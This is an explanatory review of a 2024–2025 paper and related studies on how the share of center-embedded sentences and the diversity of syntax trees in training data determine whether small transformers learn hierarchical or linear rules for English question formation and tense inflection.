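# “Sometimes I Am a Tree” by Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis: training data and the grammar rules transformers learn

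## The paper, its two grammar tasks and the earlier results

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models on English sentences that fit two grammar rules, and found that the make-up of the training data largely determines which rule a model applies to new sentences. Models trained on data rich in center-embedded sentences, where a relative clause separates the subject from its verb ("My unicorn who doesn't sing does move"), learn the correct English rule, which depends on sentence structure. Models trained on simpler sentences learn a shortcut based on word order. If the data contains too few distinct sentence structures, a model learns neither rule in a general form. For some mixtures, the result depends on the random seed, the number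 that sets a run's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis all worked at Harvard University, and Alvarez-Melis also worked at Microsoft Research. Saphra was a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute from 2023 and left in July 2026 for an assistant professorship at Boston University, according to John (2026) in *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian*.

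Two short versions of the work went to workshops at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. One workshop was on compositional learning and the other on scientific methods for understanding neural networks. Both versions had the subtitle *Data Drives Fragile Hierarchical Generalization* and covered only one task, question formation. The December 2024 preprint changed "Fragile" to "Unstable" and added a second grammar task and experiments on the diversity of the training sentences. After a revision in September 2025, the paper came out that November in the proceedings of EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, as *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs* (2025).

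### Why training data can leave the rule open

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, illustrate this with a learner that hears a blue triangle called a "blick". The word could mean "triangle" or "blue object". Whether the learner also calls a red triangle a "blick" depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever in the learner favors one generalization over another.

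English questions are the classic case in linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear the sentences that would distinguish the correct rule from the word-order shortcut, yet all learn the correct rule. He inferred that they have an innate bias toward rules that refer to sentence structure. Other linguists dispute how rare the decisive sentences are and whether the bias has to be specific to grammar. An experimenter can control every sentence used to train a neural network, and so can withhold the decisive ones completely.

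### The two tasks

In question formation, the model turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. In tense inflection, the model changes a past-tense sentence to the present tense. English past-tense verbs look the same in singular and plural ("smiled"), so the model must use the rest of the sentence to choose between "smiles" and "smile". The linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun before it, while the hierarchical rule makes it agree with its subject.

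| Example | Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, ambiguous | My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Same output |
| Question, unambiguous | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |
| Tense, ambiguous | My zebra behind the peacock smiled. | My zebra behind the peacock smiles. | Same output |
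| Tense, unambiguous | My zebra behind the peacocks smiled. | My zebra behind the peacocks smile. | My zebra behind the peacocks smiles. |

In the first unicorn sentence, "does" is both the first auxiliary and the main one, because the relative clause "that do wait" comes at the end. In the second, the relative clause "who doesn't sing" comes before the main verb, so "doesn't" is the first auxiliary and the linear rule wrongly moves it instead of the main one. The zebra sentences differ only by the "s" in "peacocks". With one peacock, the nearest noun and the subject are both singular, so the verb has the same form whichever noun it agrees with. With several peacocks, the nearest noun is plural but the subject is still singular, so the verb's form depends on which noun it agrees with.

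Every training example for the two tasks is ambiguous in this sense. The in-distribution test uses new sentences that are also all ambiguous, so a model can score 100% with either rule. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test contains only unambiguous sentences, on which a model scores 100% if it always applies the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always applies the linear rule. An OOD accuracy of 0% is therefore evidence of very regular behavior, since a model that guessed would score higher.

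For questions, the score depends only on the first word of the output, which shows which auxiliary the model moved. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) introduced this measure and the question dataset in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*. They needed the measure because their networks often dropped or confused words later in the sentence, and even the best type of network got only about 13% of the withheld questions exactly right. For tense, the score depends on whether the main verb is correct.

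The question data has four auxiliaries ("do", "does", "don't", "doesn't"), so a random guess at the first word is right about a quarter of the time. Qin and colleagues read an OOD accuracy near 25% as a sign that the model follows neither rule. This reading needs some care because the two auxiliaries in each OOD sentence always differ and both agree with the subject, so the pair is either "do" and "don't" or "does" and "doesn't". A model that chose at random between the two auxiliaries in the sentence would score about 50%, and so would one that used only the subject's number (singular or plural). A score of 25% means that the model does neither, or that it applies the linear rule to three sentences in four and the hierarchical rule to the fourth. Telling these cases apart requires looking at which wrong auxiliaries the model produces, not just its average accuracy. In tense inflection, the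 verb has only two possible forms, so random guessing gives about 50%.

### The data and the models

A context-free grammar, a small set of rewriting rules, generates the sentences. For the question task, it produces statements with no relative clause, with one on the object ("the dogs that do wait") or with one on the subject ("my unicorn who doesn't sing"). Statements of the last kind are center-embedded. Turning one into a question would reveal which rule is correct, so the question examples in the training data include none of them.

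That created a problem for McCoy and colleagues in 2018. A network that had never been trained on a relative clause attached to a subject might learn that English does not allow one there, and testing it on such sentences would then mean little. They therefore added a second task, declaration copying, in which the network repeats a statement unchanged. Each example consists of a statement, a marker that names the task, and the output. In a question example, "some unicorns do move" is followed by the question marker and "do some unicorns move?" In a copying example, "our zebra doesn't applaud the unicorn" is followed by the copying marker and the same sentence again. Copying moves no auxiliary, so the copying examples can include center-embedded sentences while the question task stays ambiguous. A copied sentence doesn't show how to form a question from it, so any influence it has on which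 rule the network learns must be indirect.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that the training set has 100,000 examples, half questions and half copies, and that the in-distribution test has 1,000 examples and the OOD test 10,000. The tense dataset, which McCoy and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the same size and has its own copying task. Its main task can itself include center-embedded sentences, as long as the noun between the subject and the verb has the same number as the subject, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinets are on the table". Qin and colleagues found that tense models reached the same OOD accuracy without the copying examples, and left those examples out of their own tense mixtures.

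Their models are very small decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most current chatbots. Each starts from random weights and learns to predict every next word of an example, including the words of the input statement. The question models have 6 layers and the tense models have 4. Each layer has 8 attention heads, which draw information from earlier words. The models represent each word as a 512-dimensional vector and have a vocabulary of 72 entries. Ahuja and colleagues used models of the same shape, which had 18 million parameters for questions and 12 million for tense.

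Training runs for 300,000 steps, or 24 passes through the data at the batch size of 8 that Ahuja and colleagues used. Qin and colleagues deliberately took these settings from earlier studies, which makes it easier to attribute a change in the outcome to a change in the data. But their main experiments repeat each condition with the same 50 random seeds, whereas Ahuja and colleagues used five.

### Earlier results

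The first studies with these datasets used recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time while keeping a running summary. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues compared three types of recurrent unit, each with and without attention, which in these networks gives access to the intermediate processing steps. They trained 100 networks of each of the six kinds. Only one kind, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) with attention, showed a strong preference for the main clause's auxiliary. The GRU without attention fronted the first auxiliary nearly every time. Networks of the same kind often differed considerably between random seeds.

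In 2020, McCoy and colleagues added tense inflection because a preference for the hierarchical rule on one task might come from some peculiarity of that task. All the sequential recurrent networks that learned the tense task, including some that had leaned toward the hierarchical rule on questions, made the verb agree with the nearest noun, with a median OOD accuracy of 5% or less. Only one network favored the hierarchical rule on both tasks. Its computation followed the correct syntax tree of each sentence, the branching diagram that shows which words belong together, and its median accuracy was 99% on questions and 94% on tense. The same network scored 5% and 7% with wrong trees that always branched to the right. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalization may need syntactic structure in the architecture itself, at least for a learner that has only text to learn from.

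They also ran a control in which the training set contained unambiguous examples. The tree-based network and an ordinary sequential GRU both learned whichever rule the examples supported, and both reached 100% first-word accuracy on questions. The architecture's bias could determine which rule a network learned when the data were ambiguous, but unambiguous examples could override that bias.

Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, added transformers to the comparison. Their transformers were three-layer encoder-decoders, in which one part of the network processes the statement and another produces the output. They trained each type of model 10 times, for at most 100 passes through the data, with early stopping, which ends training once accuracy on held-out data stops improving. All the networks did well on new ambiguous questions. On unambiguous ones, the transformers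 had a median first-word accuracy of 0.03%, the lowest of any architecture tested, with almost no variation between runs. The transformers also followed the linear rule on tense and on a third task, placing "not" in a sentence with two clauses. Petty and Frank found no evidence that the transformer architecture favors hierarchical rules, and attributed the success of large transformers on grammar benchmarks mainly to the amount of text they were trained on.

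Two years later Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, came to a different conclusion by training for longer. They trained decoder-only transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers on the two grammar tasks and a third task on nested brackets, using 10 seeds at each depth and 300,000 steps. In-distribution accuracy reached its ceiling early. OOD accuracy began to rise much later, and kept rising long after the training loss on questions flattened at around 10,000 steps. On the datasets where earlier studies had reported less than 20%, mean OOD accuracy across seeds reached 80%, and several seeds were nearly perfect.

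Murty and colleagues gave the name structural grokking to this late switch from the linear to the hierarchical rule, which comes after in-distribution accuracy has stopped improving. The name alludes to grokking, an effect Power and colleagues described in 2022, in which a network trained on a small arithmetic task first memorizes its training examples and much later begins to solve new ones of the same kind. In structural grokking, the model handles new ambiguous sentences well from early on, but its behavior on sentences where the two rules disagree changes late.

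Early stopping partly explains why Petty and Frank had missed it. When early stopping would have ended training, the models of Murty and colleagues still averaged under 40% on unambiguous questions and under 50% on tense. Depth was another factor, since the share of seeds that ever passed 80% was highest at intermediate depths, and three layers is on the shallow side. The shallow and deep models ended with about the same training loss as the successful ones, so poor fit cannot explain the difference. The two studies also used different training objectives, which Ahuja and colleagues later identified as the likely reason for the conflicting results.

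These studies attributed the choice of rule to the network's architecture, length of training or objective. In their workshop abstract, Qin and colleagues call the role of training data "less explored", which is about right, though McCoy and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that a property of the data matters even when the architecture is held constant. They trained every network type on two versions of their artificial English. One used auxiliaries like "can" and "will", which keep the same form whatever the subject, and the other used "do" and "does", which agree with it. All six types were significantly more likely to front the main auxiliary in the version with agreement.

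In later transformer studies, Petty and Frank borrowed the design of the question task, and Murty and colleagues used both grammar datasets without further processing. Qin and colleagues instead used the grammar behind those datasets to generate new training sets, varying the share of center-embedded sentences and the number of distinct syntax trees while keeping the model and its settings the same.

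## How center-embedded sentences favor the hierarchical rule

Linguists call sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" center-embedded because one clause sits in the middle of another. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" is right-branching because its relative clause comes at the end. Qin and colleagues use "right-branching" more loosely in tense inflection, where the term also covers "The keys to the cabinets are on the table". The phrase "to the cabinets" separates "keys" from "are", but it isn't a clause because it has no verb of its own.

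"Sometimes I Am a Tree" explains the effect of center embedding by noting that a language model has to predict the verbs in the input statement as well as those in the output. In a right-branching statement such as "My unicorn does move", the auxiliary directly follows the subject noun, so a model can predict "does" after "unicorn" and "do" after "unicorns" just by learning which words tend to follow which. Word pairs are not enough when a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the word before the main auxiliary is "sing", which would have the same form if the subject were plural. A longer run of preceding words would include "unicorn", but relative clauses vary in length, so the model would need a separate pattern for each length. It also has to track a subject and verb in each clause.

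Qin and colleagues argue that a tree structure is the more efficient solution for center-embedded sentences. Once a model treats "my unicorn who doesn't sing" as a single unit headed by "unicorn", it can link the subject to its verb in the same way however long the clause is. The model could then use that structure to find the main auxiliary when forming a question.

The linear rule makes no errors on the training examples, so the argument is about efficiency. The evidence comes from how models behave after training on different mixtures of sentences.

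### Copying examples and questions

The copying examples in the original question data are a mix of center-embedded and right-branching sentences. Qin and colleagues kept every question example and made three versions of the data, with no copies, only right-branching copies or only center-embedded copies. They trained 50 models on each version, and every model reached 100% on the in-distribution test. On the out-of-distribution test, none of the models trained without copies or with only right-branching copies scored above 75%, while those trained with only center-embedded copies strongly preferred the hierarchical rule.

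The type of relative clause did not change which rule models favored. Qin and colleagues call a clause subject-type when the noun it modifies is also its subject, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", and object-type when that noun is its object, as in "The keys that the bear uses are on the table". With 30 seeds per mixture, models favored the hierarchical rule on both types of test sentence, whichever type was more common in the copies.

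Familiarity could explain these results more simply. Every sentence in the question OOD test is center-embedded, so the sentence type was new to models that had never trained on it. Copying might help only by making that type familiar, which is why McCoy and colleagues added the task. In their 2024 preprint, Ahuja and colleagues had already found that removing the copies considerably lowers OOD accuracy on questions but hardly changes it on tense. They suspected that this was because training and test sentences differ more in the question task.

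Familiarity with center-embedded sentences cannot be the whole explanation. Qin and colleagues generated datasets of 50,000 questions and 50,000 copies, and varied the share of copies that were center-embedded. With none, median OOD accuracy was about 25%. With 1%, or 500 sentences, it was consistently 0%. Those 500 sentences were enough to make the models apply one rule consistently to center-embedded questions, but it was the linear rule. The models came to prefer the hierarchical rule only when a large share of the copies were center-embedded.

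Reduced exposure to center-embedded sentences is very unlikely to explain the result at the high end of the range. Replacing 1% of the center-embedded copies with right-branching ones made hierarchical generalization significantly less likely, even though 49,500 center-embedded copies remained. The hierarchical rule may still take more exposure to learn, because a model needs to know where the relative clause ends to find the main auxiliary but not to find the first one. The number of center-embedded copies in these datasets rises with their share, so the results at the low end are consistent with both explanations.

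The efficiency of trees does not readily explain this drop either. Every question example already contains a right-branching statement, so the 500 new copies only raise the number of right-branching statements from 50,000 to 50,500. They make a larger change to the relationship between sentence type and task. When all the copies are center-embedded, the model copies only center-embedded sentences and forms questions only from right-branching ones. With the 500 new copies, it has to do both with right-branching sentences. This may help weaken the hierarchical rule. If so, the share of center-embedded copies does not affect the rule only through how efficiently verbs can be predicted with trees.

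### Tense inflection and the first-noun rule

For tense inflection, Qin and colleagues kept the training set the same size, varied the ratio of right-branching to center-embedded sentences, and tested the two types separately. Models trained mostly on right-branching sentences did poorly on out-of-distribution right-branching sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", because they made the verb agree with the nearest noun. Models trained on a larger share of center-embedded sentences made the verb agree with the subject. These models did better on right-branching sentences despite having trained on fewer of them, so exposure to that sentence type cannot explain the improvement.

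The results for center-embedded test sentences are less clear. The third version of the preprint reports that models preferred the hierarchical rule on these sentences whatever the mixture. The main text of the fourth version, from September 2025, describes the models' accuracy at low shares differently, although an appendix still has the older claim.

The tense test also has a weakness that Ahuja and colleagues pointed out in their preprint. In this dataset, the first noun of a sentence is always the subject of the main verb. A model can therefore pass by making the verb agree with the first noun, which requires no knowledge of sentence structure. They suspected this of their sequence-to-sequence transformers, which learn to produce the output sentence but not to predict the input. These had scored almost as well on tense as their language models. Two checks supported the suspicion:

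- **Tree structure:** They measured how well a tree-structured network could account for each transformer's computations. The score rose during training for the language models and stayed low for the sequence-to-sequence models.
- **Word categories:** They trained simple classifiers to identify a word's syntactic category, such as "singular noun", from the network's final layer. The classifiers were 99% accurate for the language model and 50% accurate for the sequence-to-sequence model.

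The checks by Ahuja and colleagues make a first-noun rule less likely in the models Qin and colleagues trained, since those are also language models. But Ahuja and colleagues ran the checks on models trained on the original data, so the results cannot show what changes as the share of center-embedded sentences grows. The main-verb score alone shows only that models trained on many center-embedded sentences stop relying on the nearest noun. These models could be using either the subject or the first noun.

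Scoring every verb in a sentence would help distinguish the hierarchical rule from a first-noun rule. In "The keys that the bear uses are on the table", a first-noun rule correctly gives "are" but wrongly changes "uses" to "use". Ahuja and colleagues applied this stricter test to a related task, simple agreement, in which a model trains only on present-tense sentences and predicts their verbs. A first-noun rule would score 33%, and their transformers did substantially better.

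An appendix result in Qin and colleagues is another reason to run this test on the tense models. With 99% center-embedded training sentences and 30 seeds per mixture, accuracy on all three test sets (subject-type, object-type and right-branching sentences) rose with the share of subject-type clauses in training. Models trained mostly on object-type clauses still clearly preferred the hierarchical rule, but less strongly. If the preference came from tracking two nested subject-verb pairs, object-type clauses should have the stronger effect, because only they introduce a second subject. In a subject-type sentence, the first noun is the subject of both verbs, so the advantage of these sentences fits a first-noun rule at least as well.

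No equally simple rule both fits the training data and passes the question test. Fronting the last auxiliary comes closest. It works for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" but fails on training examples such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", where the last auxiliary belongs to the relative clause. Familiarity could therefore explain only the question results, and a first-noun rule could explain only the tense results.

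### The training objective and the simpler grammar

In the published version of their study (2025), Ahuja and colleagues trace hierarchical generalization to the training objective. They trained transformers with five objectives on English questions, German questions, tense inflection, passive sentences and simple agreement. Only language modeling, predicting every word of the input and output, gave high OOD accuracy on all five tasks. It averaged about 76% on English questions and on tense inflection. The alternatives included predicting only the output sentence, choosing the right auxiliary from a list and filling in masked words. On English questions, none of the alternatives matched language modeling at any network size tested, and the best of them averaged 60%. The preprint also reports that a GRU, an older type of recurrent network, learned the hierarchical rule for questions when trained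 as a language model but not when trained only on outputs.

An effect of the language-modeling objective is compatible with an effect of the data. Qin and colleagues train all their models with this objective, but which rule a model learns depends on the data mixture, so the objective alone is not sufficient for the hierarchical rule. The objective may even be what allows the copied statements to influence which rule a model learns. A language model has to predict a center-embedded statement word by word before copying it, including the verb form that follows the relative clause. A model trained only on the output can copy the statement without having to predict that verb form.

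Ahuja and colleagues also proposed a reason why language modeling favors the hierarchical rule, which is that a hierarchical grammar can be the simpler description of whole sentences. They compared grammars using Bayes' rule:

p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) · p(G)

Here D is a set of sentence types, each a sequence of word categories such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb". The posterior p(G | D) combines the prior p(G), which is lower for a grammar G with more symbols and rules, and the likelihood p(D | G), which is higher the more closely the grammar fits the data.

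Their context-free grammar makes verbs agree with their subjects. Their regular grammar builds a sentence from left to right and makes each verb agree with the most recent noun. They also included a flat grammar, which lists every sentence type separately, and a one-state grammar, which lets any word category follow any other. The table gives logarithms, so the number closest to zero is the best in each column.

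| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Likelihood, 120 types | Posterior, 120 types | Posterior, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| Flat | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the context-free grammar has the highest posterior, because the regular grammar fits only slightly better and needs 63 rules instead of 38. With 12 types, the one-state grammar has the highest posterior. Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences of the 120 types scored close to 100% on the main verb in the out-of-distribution test. Those trained on as many sentences of the 12 types scored close to 50%, which shows no preference for either rule.

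Qin and colleagues object that this account does not explain why models learn the hierarchical rule later than the linear one, or why results differ across random seeds. Ahuja and colleagues describe their result as a correlation and leave the delay unexplained. The objection identifies gaps in the account but does not refute it, because the posterior describes only what an ideal learner would conclude from the data, not how long a network takes to reach that conclusion or where it starts.

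Some of the evidence fits both accounts. The larger set of sentence types differs from the smaller one mainly by including relative clauses, on subjects as well as objects. The data that favored the context-free grammar was therefore also the data with center-embedded sentences.

The accounts differ on whether the proportion of center-embedded sentences matters. The Bayesian calculation counts each sentence type once, however many training sentences belong to it. Two mixtures with the same sentence types would therefore favor the same grammar, even if center-embedded sentences made up 1% of one and 90% of the other. In the question experiments, models consistently learned the linear rule at 1%, while at 90% some learned the hierarchical rule. A calculation that counted individual sentences might explain this, but Ahuja and colleagues applied theirs only to simple agreement, where they could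 write the competing grammars by hand.

### What a change of architecture does

Architecture matters even when the training data stays the same. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) replaced some of a transformer's attention layers with a stack and trained it on the standard question data. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Parsing programs use one to track phrases that have started but not ended, such as a main clause interrupted by a relative clause. The models were small, with about 200,000 parameters, and the results are averages over five runs.

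DuSell and Cotterell measured how likely a model is to produce the whole question correctly, as well as the right first word. A transformer with one nondeterministic stack layer, which can track several possible parses at once, produced the full hierarchical output 32% of the time, compared with a typical 0% in earlier work. An ordinary transformer of the same size favored the main auxiliary as the first word, but its full outputs favored the linear rule. First-word accuracy, which Qin and colleagues used for their question results, can therefore overstate how completely a model applies the hierarchical rule.

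The stack helped more on some tasks than on others. On a version of tense inflection that uses forms of "do", all the transformers still favored the linear rule, including those with stacks. DuSell and Cotterell conclude from this variation that their models are probably sensitive to the data too, citing Qin and colleagues.

### Degrees of embedding and the poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky claimed that children hear too little to work out rules like the one for questions, which is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Qin and colleagues relate their results to two positions in this debate. Kenneth Wexler argued in 1980 that all the syntactic rules of English can be learned from "degree 2" sentences, which Qin and colleagues describe as having one clause nested within another. David Lightfoot argued in 1989 that children can manage with sentences of lower degree.

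Qin and colleagues find support for both Wexler and Lightfoot. Their models did not come to prefer the hierarchical rule from degree 1 sentences alone, at least without a stronger bias in the architecture, which supports Wexler. But although all the question examples were of degree 1, models still extended the hierarchical rule to degree 2 questions when the sentences they copied were complex enough, which supports Lightfoot. A learner may not need complex examples of a particular rule if it meets complex sentences elsewhere.

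"Sometimes I Am a Tree" supports Wexler less strongly than Lightfoot. Its experiments vary the position of the embedded clause, while "degree" measures how deeply clauses are nested. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" counts as right-branching in these experiments, although it has one clause nested within another, as a center-embedded sentence does. The support for Lightfoot does not depend on this distinction, since it requires only that the question examples lack the decisive sentence type.

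Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested language models under conditions closer to a child's. They trained transformers on 10, 30 and 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech, after removing the sentences that directly support the correct rule for questions and for three other phenomena. They then measured how often the models assigned a higher probability to a grammatical sentence, such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?", than to an ungrammatical counterpart. For questions, the models did so in 54% to 56% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Restoring the direct evidence at its natural rate, about 0.2% of sentences for questions, made little difference. Models trained on 100 million words of unfiltered text scored 52%, which is not reliably above chance. Children consistently apply the correct rule from about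 age four and a half, when they have heard an estimated 10 to 50 million words.

Indirect evidence therefore had some effect in ordinary text, as Lightfoot's position requires, but a much smaller one than in the artificial language of Qin and colleagues. Yang and colleagues did not vary the share of center-embedded sentences, so their study does not directly test whether more of them would help. Models trained on the same amounts of Wikipedia text, which has denser syntax, scored 59% to 61% on questions. The difference is in the direction expected if complex sentences help, but Wikipedia also differs in vocabulary and subject matter, and in their statistical analysis Yang and colleagues found better results on questions for the child-oriented text.

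Yang and colleagues also tried building biases into models trained on 10 million words. They used initial training on a formal language of matching brackets, guidance from syntax trees, and a memory limit that relaxed over time. These biases improved the models' grammar in general, but each helped with only some of the four phenomena.

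## Why some training runs settle on a rule and others do not

Qin and colleagues use "unstable" for out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy that swings during a single training run, and "inconsistent" for results that differ between random seeds on the same data. Either can occur without the other. For example, if fifty runs all settled early, half on the linear rule and half on the hierarchical one, the results would be inconsistent but each run would be stable.

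The original question data produces both effects. In the runs that Qin and colleagues plotted, the models behaved much alike until the training loss leveled off. OOD accuracy was then 0% in every run, so each model was applying the linear rule. After that, the runs diverged. OOD accuracy began to rise, but in many runs it fluctuated widely instead of climbing steadily. Some seeds never stabilized, even though the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, shrank during training.

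Training loss and in-distribution accuracy do not show which runs learned the English rule, or whether a run will still follow the same rule a few thousand steps later. Both measures were stable within each run and consistent across seeds. The two rules give the same output for every training question, so a model can switch between them without making more errors on the training data.

### Total variation and rule commitment

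Qin and colleagues measure the swings with total variation, the average change in OOD accuracy from one saved checkpoint to the next:

TV = (|a₂ − a₁| + |a₃ − a₂| + … + |aₙ − aₙ₋₁|) / (n − 1)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the OOD accuracies at n checkpoints, written as fractions. A run of 300,000 steps with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps has 150 of them. If accuracy stays at 0% and then jumps once to 100%, one of the 149 changes is 1 and the others are 0, so total variation, their average size, is about 0.007. A steady climb from 0% to 100% gives the same value, because its small changes also add up to 1. A single case of structural grokking, the late switch from the linear to the hierarchical rule, therefore hardly counts as instability. A run that alternates between 20% and 80% from one checkpoint to the next has a total variation of 0.6.

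Runs that stay at 0%, 25% or 100% all have a total variation of zero, so a low value does not show which rule a model learned, or whether it learned one. Total variation is also an average over the whole run, so a model that alternates between 20% and 80% for the first half of training and then settles still gets about 0.3.

For this reason, Qin and colleagues also report rule commitment in some experiments. A run counts as committed if its final OOD accuracy is above 95% or below 5%. This measure uses only the final checkpoint, so a run with wide swings could count as committed if training happened to stop at an extreme. The two measures together are more informative than either alone.

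### Mixed training data

For the main experiment on stability, Qin and colleagues used five question datasets with different shares of center-embedded copies. They made new copies by filling the syntax trees of the original ones with other words, which kept the distribution of structures the same. They trained models with 50 random seeds on each dataset and plotted every run's total variation against its final OOD accuracy.

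Stable runs end with test accuracy near 0% or near 100%, and unstable runs end in between, so a plot of instability against accuracy is shaped like a horseshoe. Mixing the two sentence types in the training data produces more unstable runs, although some runs on mixed data still settle on one of the rules. The plot for tense inflection has the same shape when the test sentences are right-branching.

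Part of the horseshoe follows from how the measures work. A run whose accuracy is still swinging when training stops will usually end somewhere in the middle, and accuracy has less room to move near 0% or 100%. The more informative finding is that runs on these mixtures stabilize only by settling on a rule. In principle, a model could be stable without one. If it fronted the main auxiliary in the same 60% of test sentences from early in training to the end, its total variation would be close to zero.

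The median accuracy that Qin and colleagues report drops sharply when right-branching sentences replace just 1% of the center-embedded copies. But when runs cluster at two extremes, a modest change in the odds that a run ends with high accuracy can cause a sharp drop in the median. If 27 of 50 runs end near 100% and the others near 0%, the median is near 100%. If three of those 27 runs end near 0% instead, the median is near 0%.

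### The number of distinct sentence structures

Data can also be too uniform for a model to learn a general rule. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same syntax tree because both consist of a determiner, noun, verb, determiner and noun, grouped in the same way. Qin and colleagues define a dataset's diversity as the number of distinct syntax trees in it, so 50,000 different sentences can have a diversity of 1.

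Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis first varied diversity in data that favors the hierarchical rule, where all the copies are center-embedded. They kept the questions and the total number of copies the same and changed only the number of distinct trees among the copies, so the less diverse data had more examples of each tree. With fewer than 5 trees, training was stable but the models did not settle on a rule. With 5 to 20 trees, OOD accuracy oscillated. With 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

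Qin and colleagues call the low end of this range memorization. The models memorize sentence structures rather than individual sentences, and an additional test supports this description. It uses tree-edit distance, the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one syntax tree into another. Two sentences that differ only in vocabulary have a distance of 0. For each sentence type in the OOD test, Qin and colleagues calculated the distance to the closest tree among the copies.

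When all the copies shared one center-embedded tree, models applied the hierarchical rule to questions with that tree or a similar one. Accuracy fell as the questions' trees became less similar to it, reaching about 25% for the least similar. Qin and colleagues treat 25% as random guessing. When the copies included five different trees, accuracy no longer depended on this similarity.

Even at a distance of 0, the one-tree models did more than recall an answer, because they had only copied sentences with that structure and never turned one into a question. But sentences with the same tree also have the same number of words, so the main auxiliary is always in the same position, and a model could find it there without any general grasp of sentence structure.

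More diverse copies may also make the test more familiar, because with more trees they could match more of the structures in the OOD questions, which are all center-embedded. This could explain some of the improvement at 50 trees. The five-tree models did about as well on distant structures as on close ones, which suggests that familiarity is not the full explanation. However, five trees is at the lower edge of the unstable range, so this result does not cover the models that reliably commit to a rule.

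For data that favors the linear rule, Qin and colleagues could not vary diversity in the same way. In right-branching sentences the auxiliary always follows the subject noun, which they say leaves no natural way to add variety. They instead used copies that were 99% right-branching and 1% center-embedded, and varied only the trees of the center-embedded 1%. The same three regimes appeared:

| Trees among the center-embedded copies | All copies center-embedded | 99% of copies right-branching |
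|---|---|---|
| Few | Stable, no general rule | Stable, no general rule |
| Intermediate number | Unstable | Unstable |
| Many | Stable, hierarchical rule | Stable, linear rule |

In the right-hand column, only 500 of the 50,000 copies vary. The experiment shows that varied center-embedded sentences help a model apply the linear rule consistently to center-embedded questions. Whether more varied right-branching sentences would have the same effect is unknown. Right-branching sentences allow some variety, since "My unicorn does move" and "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" have different trees.

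Qin and colleagues conclude that data diversity determines whether a model learns a general rule, and that data complexity (the share of center-embedded sentences) determines which rule it learns. The two experiments fit this well, because the same increase in diversity led to opposite rules depending on that share. High complexity favors the hierarchical rule, but models can settle on a rule without it, since they learn the linear rule when only 1% of the copies are center-embedded.

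### Competition as an explanation of grokking

Qin and colleagues explain both kinds of grokking as competition. In structural grokking, right-branching sentences favor the linear rule and center-embedded ones favor the hierarchical rule. While neither rule dominates, training is unstable, and the model can still adopt the hierarchical rule late in training. Without competing data, they argue, a model learns one of the rules immediately. In classic grokking, where a network first memorizes its training examples and much later solves new ones, memorized patterns compete with a general rule. Qin and colleagues consider memorization "just another rule" that fits the training data.

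Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis show that mixed data and intermediate diversity make training less stable. The idea that two rules compete inside the network is an inference from this result. The link to classic grokking is more tentative, because classic grokking is a delayed improvement on new examples of the same kind as the training data, while the diversity experiments measure accuracy on a different kind of sentence. Qin and colleagues write only of "potential" grokking in those experiments.

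The claim about data without competition is also hard to check on the question task. All the training questions use right-branching statements, so even the data with only center-embedded copies contains both sentence types. Only the datasets with only right-branching copies or no copies have a single type. The claim implies that models trained with only right-branching copies should learn the linear rule at once, but their accuracy of about 25% suggests that they don't apply it consistently to center-embedded questions.

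Ahuja and colleagues provide more direct evidence that one network can contain both rules. They used pruning, which removes parts of a trained network to see what the remainder can do. They attached a gate to each of a model's 48 attention heads, froze the weights, and trained the gates to close as many heads as possible while still meeting one of three goals:

- **Fit the training data.** This should leave a compressed version of the full model.
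- **Answer OOD questions correctly.** They used 1% of the OOD test for this, and it should leave a subnetwork that follows the hierarchical rule.
- **Fit the training data but fail on those OOD questions.** This should leave a subnetwork that follows the linear rule.

After 15,000 training steps, one full model had an out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy of 30%. Pruning its attention heads to fit the training data removed about 80% of them and lowered OOD accuracy to 23%. Pruning for correct OOD answers left a subnetwork with 100% OOD accuracy, while pruning for wrong ones left a subnetwork with 0% that still answered every in-distribution question correctly.

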